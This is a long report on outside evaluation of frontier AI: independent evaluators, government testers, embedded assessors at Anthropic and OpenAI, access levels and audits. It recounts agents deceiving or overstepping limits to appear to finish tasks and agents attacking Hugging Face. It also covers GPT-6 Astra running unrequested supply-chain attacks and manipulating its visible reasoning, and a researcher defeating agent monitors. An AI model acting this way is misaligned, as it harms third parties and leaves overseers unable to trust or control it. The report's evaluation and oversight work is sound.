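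Developers could meet part of the objection without revealing secrets. Ahmad and colleagues list what a company might disclose about a campaign: the versions tested and when, the subjects covered, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced the company's decisions. Amazon named its testers and described their methods, so others can at least judge whether the right people asked sensible questions. Ahmad and colleagues also want people outside the company to set the thresholds for acceptable risk, which would stop a developer from deciding after the test how bad a result must be to count as unacceptable. Developers can also let testers publish their full findings, as METR did with its report on GPT-5 under OpenAI's terms.

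## Independent evaluators and government institutes

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe by acting on their own, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the risks of AI automating AI research. METR (2026) did not think the evidence adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion. It objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a survey Anthropic had cited about the use of its model. It also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

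An evaluator that controls its own conclusions can disagree with the developer in public, which also makes its agreement more credible. If METR had been a commissioned tester, Anthropic would probably have decided whether METR's findings were published. METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk of sabotage after reading an unredacted report on the subject, and readers can give that agreement some weight because they know METR also publishes its disagreements.

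Control over methods also lets an evaluator run the same tests on competing models. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury of the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence warned that letting companies write and grade their own tests can limit standardisation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023, covering OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR produced three of them without the developer's involvement.

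### AEF-1 and SecureBio's rules

Evaluators mean different things by independence, so the AI Evaluator Forum set out minimum conditions for it in a standard called AEF-1. The Forum is an association of evaluation organisations, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) counts twelve members. One member, SecureBio, the biosecurity group that helped test GPT-5, co-developed AEF-1 and has published its own rules under each of the standard's five clauses.

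*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) quotes the clause on access and resources, which requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Where relevant, this includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), information about training, the developer's own test results and known weaknesses. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one users will get, and for another without filters or safety training, but it cannot compel developers to provide them. If a developer gives it too little, SecureBio says so in its public report so that readers know how far to trust the result.

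Under the conflict-of-interest clause, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no money for other assessments. It discloses whether the company paid, and never accepts funding that depends on the results.

A checklist attached to the standard includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that this wording misses people who have just left the company or are about to join it. In his example, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR could still correctly answer "no". Bak-Coleman links to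 METR's own disclosures, so the duty to disclose seems to have revealed what the checklist missed. The gap would be easy to close. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

Analytic autonomy means the evaluator chooses its methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, because the developer could otherwise quote its findings out of context.

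To make its methods transparent, SecureBio reports which tests it ran, the software and settings it used, the results, which model versions it had access to and for how long. It also explains how any limits on access probably affected its judgement of the risk. Readers can then distinguish a model that failed a dangerous task from one that the evaluator had little time to test.

The clause on sensitive information is the hardest to apply, because it allows the evaluator to withhold information. SecureBio withholds material that could help someone cause biological harm, which it identifies using a reference collection called the BioTIER refusal set, consultation with academics, civil society and governments, or both. It also protects intellectual property. Developers may not remove results to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding, and SecureBio tells readers whether any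 redactions materially affect its conclusions. But a test score can be both commercially sensitive and unflattering, and the rules don't specify who would settle a dispute about it.

SecureBio goes beyond the standard in some respects, such as publishing corrections and keeping some test items secret from developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) mentions early adoption of AEF-1 and links to work by METR, SecureBio and the research nonprofit Transluce. It also says that such conditions still need to be standardised and enforced.

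### What an evaluator can do with more access

AEF-1 requires sufficient access but doesn't specify how much access each test needs. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it and time to work. They want to reduce false negatives, where an evaluator misses a dangerous ability, and false positives, where an evaluator overestimates one. The table gives an example of each.

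| Level | What the evaluator gets | A danger it may otherwise miss | A false alarm it can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, the model's written reasoning, checkpoints, a version without safety training, the ability to switch filters off, and at least 20 working days | An ability hidden behind a refusal | A single success that does not recur in repeated tests |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus further training on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities of possible words, and the filters' responses | An ability that prompting alone does not bring out | A high score that came from chance |
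| AL3 | All of AL2, plus the model's internal calculations, direct access to the filters, full internal test reports, and more than 20 working days | Deliberate underperformance, or bad behaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off | An alarming internal result that came from a faulty method |

The word probabilities at AL2 show how deeper access improves a measurement. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, then draws one. An evaluator who sees only the answers has to estimate the probability of a particular answer by asking again and again. If the true rate is *p*, the standard error after *n* attempts is

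√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a true rate of 30% and 100 attempts, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so one careful evaluator might report 26% and another 34%. If the test is a multiple-choice question, an evaluator with AL2 access can read the 30% directly. The advantage is smaller for long answers, which a model can word in many ways.

Charnock and colleagues would reserve AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, use AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and use AL3 for still larger jumps when the model's release depends on the test. The levels are their interpretation of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access and describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

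Evaluators often get less access than even the lowest level provides. Apollo Research and AISI, the British government's tester, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no developer appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 working days, and no outside evaluator had tried AL3 methods on a closed model. The comparison relies on public documents, so companies may have given more access than they disclosed.

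Developers have a security reason to limit evaluators' access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and access to its internal calculations could help someone reconstruct more of it. Charnock and colleagues respond that evaluators can work through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers, and they consider AL2 "clearly within reach". An interface would remove the need to give every evaluator a copy of the model, though information could still leak from an evaluator's own systems.

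An evaluator also needs to know what the developer has already found. Before METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI assured METR that the findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That assurance was better than nothing, but METR could not check it without the full internal reports, which are part of AL3.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published an assessment of the AI agents working inside four companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR wanted to find out whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful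 and whether the company's safeguards would stop them.

METR measured the agents' ability with six benchmarks, four of its own and two from elsewhere, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. The agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

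To assess the agents' behaviour, METR collected incidents from system cards, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and how much it tried to conceal. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

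Testing the safeguards required a person on site, so a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its agents. The researcher disabled or fooled it with modest effort. The researcher was standing in for an AI model but could think privately, whereas the most advanced models still needed to reason in writing, where the monitors could read it, to solve hard problems. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR therefore judged that it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors in the same way.

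METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR also predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had started those agents itself to test their hacking ability, so this was not the kind of rogue deployment METR had described. But the agents attacked another company without permission, which makes METR's warning look well judged.

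These conclusions depend on how companies use and monitor their models internally, so a tester who saw only finished products could not have reached them. Relying on the companies for this information also limits the report. For example, METR relied on their statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed.

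METR used a similar approach in a later study of Anthropic alone, interviewing staff and analysing internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported, but Anthropic's redactions limited the detail it could give. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", but that publishing what drove the speedup would have given competitors a roadmap. He accepted that the redactions, which kept readers from seeing all the reasons for METR's conclusions, made its work harder to check.

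### Government testers in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST.

Both obtain unreleased models by agreement with the developers. NIST announced in August 2024 that the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release. Microsoft has since begun providing models for testing too. The institute also arranged for a private company, Scale AI, to test models for developers of any size, who could choose whether to share the results with the government.

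Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the two institutes several versions of the classifiers that filter dangerous requests and answers, along with the classifiers' scores, design details and lists of known weaknesses. This lets testers look for gaps in a safeguard directly instead of guessing how it works from the model's refusals.

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra required less access. OpenAI provided the model before its release with the cyber classifiers switched off, which falls within AL1. AISI then observed the model in a complete simulation, so no real system was at risk. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a supplier they trust, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the task.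 The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

Astra therefore overstepped its task more than four times as often as the older model. This comparison is more informative than either percentage alone, since the rates would probably change in a different simulation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, warned in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the specific setting. Astra is also skilled at recognising tests, so it may have attacked more readily because it knew that the targets were not real, or it may have behaved better than it would have in normal use. Because the classifiers were off, the test also could not show how often the finished product would carry out such attacks.

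AISI published the result on 28 September 2026, after OpenAI had begun releasing Astra. A government tester can therefore publish a finding that embarrasses a developer, although in this case the first users had to decide whether to use the model without seeing the finding. The British and American institutes had also published a joint report on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Charnock and colleagues cite accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic for the work on classifiers, so readers depend partly on the companies whose safeguards were attacked. Both the institutes and the companies have reason to leave working attacks out of their publications.

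A government institute's independence differs from a nonprofit's mainly in whom it has to please. Taxpayers fund it, so it can lose a developer's goodwill without losing its budget. It can also draw on classified knowledge that a nonprofit cannot get. But it answers to a government, which can change its priorities and may want to attract AI investment or use the same models for defence. The UK and US institutes both had "safety" in their names until their governments renamed them in 2025. The renaming isn't evidence about the quality of their tests, but it illustrates that politicians decide the institutes' purpose.

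METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers do give it access to their models and free use of them. It can criticise a company and a government in the same report. But it needs donors who will keep supporting it after an unwelcome finding, and it has no official standing when a developer refuses a request. A result that an independent evaluator and a government institute reach separately is more credible than a result from either alone, because they are open to different pressures.

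### Access that the developer can withdraw

Neither independent evaluators nor government institutes can require a developer to give them access, so testing may well miss the companies that most need it. METR had to negotiate agreements to assess the four companies, and the law firm Neal &amp; Leroy (2026) advised on them. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, describes the timing and depth of outside assessment as the developers' choice. xAI was not among the four companies, so METR's report offers no assurance about xAI's internal agents.

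The threat of losing access could also influence evaluators who have it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they test, which can create a conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this. An evaluator may meet every condition and still soften a report in the hope of being invited to test the next model, and neither a checklist nor a reader would detect it.

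METR's experience with Anthropic counts against the strongest version of this worry. METR published its critical review in May 2026, and from mid-August it received what it called "unprecedented access to internal data". In October and November, it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. But METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, and excluding it would have looked bad for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. A smaller organisation might not have the same protection.

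Evaluators can also test some models without a company's permission. METR's three evaluations without company involvement covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by companies or vendors they select. That is nearly true for unreleased models, closed models without their safeguards, and agents that only a company's staff can use.

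The Federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want companies to accept limits on retaliation, including lawsuits, and want funding to continue after an unflattering report. These measures would make it safer to criticise a developer, but the developer could still refuse to give the critic access. A draft European rule goes further by specifying the European Commission's legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), the Commission could access model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and would have every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. A company could not withdraw that access because it disliked a report, but the Commission would still need people who know what to test.

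## Evaluators placed inside the company

An embedded evaluator belongs to another organisation but works inside the developer, with access to some of its internal systems, records or staff. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were opening their offices to outside evaluators, though no law required it. A METR researcher had tested Anthropic's agent monitoring from inside the company earlier that year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed broader placements in a September essay, and Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would get "employee-like access".

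### What a test of the finished model leaves out

Suppose a developer claims that its newest model has never tried to evade the company's monitoring. An outsider who has only the finished model can give it opportunities to misbehave and record what it does. But the claim is about the model's past work for the company's engineers, and the records of that work are on the company's servers.

A model may behave well in a test because its training rewarded honesty, or because its developers noticed dishonest behaviour and trained the model until their tests no longer detected any. The finished model could give the same answers in both cases, so an evaluator needs the training data, earlier checkpoints and a record of what the developers changed to tell them apart. The decision to release a model is also hard to judge from outside, because it depends on results the company may not have published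 and on how its staff weighed them. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could not see which tests had counted against it.

Companies also use their models before releasing them. METR argued in a January 2025 post, listed in its *Updates*, that testing before release does not adequately manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public has access to it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) therefore assessed companies instead of single models, and METR designed the assessment to recur periodically, whether or not a release is due. A team already working inside the company is well placed to carry out these repeated assessments.

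Such a team could also respond faster to an incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company at first gave three outside researchers only two days on site. It invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than human researchers'.

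### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October 2026. Reuters reported that the company is developing three tiers of access.

Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. The need for approval is in some tension with SecureBio's own rule of publishing alongside the developer. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

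In the second tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly. In the third tier, evaluators have similar publication rights and also get access close to an employee's.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch.

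Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. METR can do most of its work without customer data. The exclusion of privileged information could matter more, because lawyers often direct a company's investigation of a serious incident, and some of the most candid accounts of what went wrong may then be privileged.

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic cannot veto the findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

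Evaluators can use their right to object to tell readers that something is missing, but readers still don't get the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study showed. A person familiar with earlier dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that disputes arise because the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk.

A few days before the announcement, the news agency had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. One of them, with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, will cover adversarial testing among other work. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face.

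### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI divided the work among more organisations and gave each a narrower task. On 16 November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The first assessments concern models during training and internal use. They complement OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular purpose.

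Apollo has the most clearly defined task. Six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the four claims that Apollo will assess. In substance, they are:

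1. OpenAI's training gave models no incentive for subversion.
2. Models do not resort to subversion even when skilled testers try to provoke it.
3. No model has tried subversion while OpenAI's own staff were using it.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Each claim needs different evidence. For the first, Apollo can examine training data, checkpoints and records of how OpenAI's staff intervened in training. Testing the second requires someone to attack the model, which is the closest of the three to ordinary red-teaming. For the third, Apollo needs the monitoring records and the behaviour that monitors flagged while OpenAI's staff were using the models.

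The second and third claims depend on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving any readable sign, a clean test or monitoring record would prove much less. The fourth claim may also be the hardest to establish, because GPT-6 Astra can already manipulate its visible reasoning. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

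METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results, so it can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, using a sample of checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. It can set its own priorities and run its own experiments, but only on this run and under the access, resource and safety arrangements it agrees with OpenAI. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

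Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after its main training. It wants to know how well these tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without achieving the task's purpose. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December. They will be able to use a handful of models, at least one of which is used only inside OpenAI, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They will also be able to read selected tests, safety case documents and many transcripts, and run some of their own tests.

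Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations. It will use its own software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms it is supplementation, because Goodfire mostly gives the developer extra expertise. That may make OpenAI's models safer, but people outside the company can rely on it less than on the work of the other three.

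### The six parts of OpenAI's protocol

OpenAI decides what access each assessor needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with the staff responsible. The scope can change during the work. Transluce, for example, can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

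Transluce's staff will work in OpenAI's offices on devices that OpenAI provides. OpenAI tried similar rules between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its monitoring systems. Reuters reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that both researchers worked under escort and that their OpenAI devices never left the premises.

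Such rules let outsiders see sensitive material without taking copies away. Evaluators' own systems can also be attacked. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. The drawback of working on company devices, which both Anthropic and OpenAI supply to evaluators, is that the developer could in principle watch what the evaluators are looking into.

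If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact there. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the full report without redactions, so Transluce can warn the board about findings it cannot make public.

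**Employee discussions and attestation.** Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish information from these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

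Attestation is reasonable because an employee may misremember a test or know only part of what happened, and a formal statement gives Apollo a more reliable source to cite. The rule on approaches is harder to defend, because an employee who thinks the company is hiding a problem would probably not want the company to know about the conversation.

**Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.** A cooling-off period usually bars someone from moving straight from one organisation to another when the move would create a conflict of interest. The METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic illustrate this risk. Conflicts can also involve whole organisations. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for conflicts of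 interest, security and confidentiality.

**Publication and responsible disclosure.** Apollo and Transluce write their own reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but it can't ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Both organisations can explain how the redactions affected their conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which was among the principles for outside assessments it issued in September. A delay makes sense for a working attack, as long as it is temporary.

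The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it can test at least one of them. If the pilot included a model like GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI then shelved it, Transluce could tell the board committee, but not the public, what was wrong with it.

| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training runs, tests and records, agreed separately with each assessor |
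| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to treat METR's team like colleagues | Apollo and Transluce can talk to employees approved by OpenAI and can ask for others |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope; OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
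| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories; METR can dispute a redaction publicly | Apollo: confidential information. Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information. Both can explain the effect on their conclusions |
| Right to publish | No approval needed for assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, and Apollo needs attestation or independent evidence for what employees say |

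### The conditions evaluators asked for

Before either company announced its terms, evaluators had said what they wanted. The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt. They set five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent. Developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
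2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak freely to the developer's board. Redactions are temporary and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering work, and evaluators can count on keeping their funding.
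5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. The only exceptions protect data belonging to customers and other third parties.

METR and Transluce meet much of the first condition because neither accepts payment from the company for this work. METR's professional ties to AI companies are closer. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that its staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. The letter asks evaluators to disclose and mitigate such ties. A stricter rule might exclude many of the people who know how these companies work. Goodfire is a harder case because it offers OpenAI a service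 as well as an assessment.

OpenAI does better on the second condition because it chose four organisations with different methods. At Anthropic, only METR has employee-level access, so if METR overlooks something, no second team with the same access can catch it.

The arrangements only partly meet the third condition. Transluce can contact OpenAI's board committee directly, as the signatories asked, and its plan to publish refused requests makes the terms easier to judge. But the ban on publishing results about internal models goes well beyond temporary redaction, and "other non-public information" could cover almost anything OpenAI hasn't announced. Anthropic's categories are narrower, and METR can argue about them in public.

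The terms that Transluce lists do not include protection from retaliation. METR has some financial protection because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A smaller evaluator would be more exposed if a developer sued it or ended the arrangement.

Anthropic comes much closer to meeting the fifth condition, though its exclusions for model architecture and privileged information are broader than the letter allows. OpenAI clearly does not meet the condition. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

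METR made its own proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Anthropic's terms for METR meet most of these requests. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment there would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Apollo's rules on contact with employees do not allow a confidential interview with someone OpenAI has not approved.

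### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

Critics compared OpenAI's terms with the promise Altman made in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to employees helps outsiders find their blind spots. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objected that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what it covers.

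OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September.

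The critics are right about the pledge. Employees do not normally need permission to talk to colleagues, and an assessor who has to ask for each additional record can ask only for those they know exist. OpenAI explained in its reply why it started cautiously, but not why Altman had promised more.

The assessments need different kinds of access, so they can still be useful even though the company fell short of its pledge. Transluce can judge a test for deception by reading it, examining transcripts and trying it on models, and may not need access to Slack. Limited access is a bigger problem for Apollo's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If a monitor missed an incident, the monitoring records will not show it, and the first sign might be an engineer telling a colleague that an agent did something odd. An outsider who can't read such messages or talk freely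 to that engineer may conclude that nothing happened.

Mowshowitz, writing on 28 November, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. He found it more encouraging that OpenAI later released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, so the pilot will run into January. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

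### Six people and a whole company

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. These examiners can follow a bank's decisions as they happen and learn which records to ask for, and METR's team could do the same at Anthropic.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks Anthropic's arrangement compares poorly with bank supervision. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Anthropic's six evaluators, who have the same access as employees, must keep up with risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results while designing their own tests. Krell expects that something will go unreviewed.

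METR's work after the Hugging Face break-in supports him. The material from that one incident was too much for three people, and their AI assistants were a poor substitute for more researchers. A longer placement gives METR's team more time but also far more to examine.

Six people can do a good job if the question is narrow enough. Apollo's team is the same size and covers four claims about OpenAI's models. METR's remit at Anthropic covers the company's risks, incidents and practices, so METR will have to choose what to examine. Readers can rely on its findings much more for the parts it examined than for the rest. METR could help them by publishing a list of what it did not examine, as Apollo intends to do. Krell wants Anthropic to take in more evaluators as its models become more capable.

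Even with more people, METR would lack the authority of bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can demand records and order a bank to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, which Anthropic can withdraw, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR does have more freedom to publish what it finds, since bank supervisors generally keep their findings about individual banks confidential.

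## Formal audits and legal duties to test

When testing is voluntary, each company decides which outsiders test its models and when, and a careless company can refuse outside testing altogether.

Competition adds to the problem. A developer that holds a model back for two months of outside testing gives its rivals a two-month lead. A law requiring all developers to undergo such testing would remove most of that disadvantage, and a company could not avoid the requirement by choosing a more lenient evaluator or none.

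Standardised audits would let customers see what access external testers had. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Two system cards can both mention "external testing" even if one company allowed a week of prompting and the other opened its training records. Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for audits as well as relevant experience.

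The paper recommends that insurers and government buyers insist on audits, which could make audits more common without a law. A law could also require tests but set few standards for their quality, so the specific duties that existing rules place on developers matter.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The paper proposes audits in which outsiders with secure access to non-public information would check a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how confident the auditor is and what the auditor has not checked. The level does not measure how safe the company is, since an auditor could be very confident that the company's safeguards are poor. The AALs are also separate from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, which cover single evaluations of a model.

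| Level | Scope | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Duration | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system and the decisions about it | Several versions of the model through an interface, filters that can be switched off, a few internal documents | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model | A few weeks to a few months | Already possible |
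| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Some access to model internals, full safety cases, samples of training logs, past incidents, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Months at least | Early to mid-2026 |
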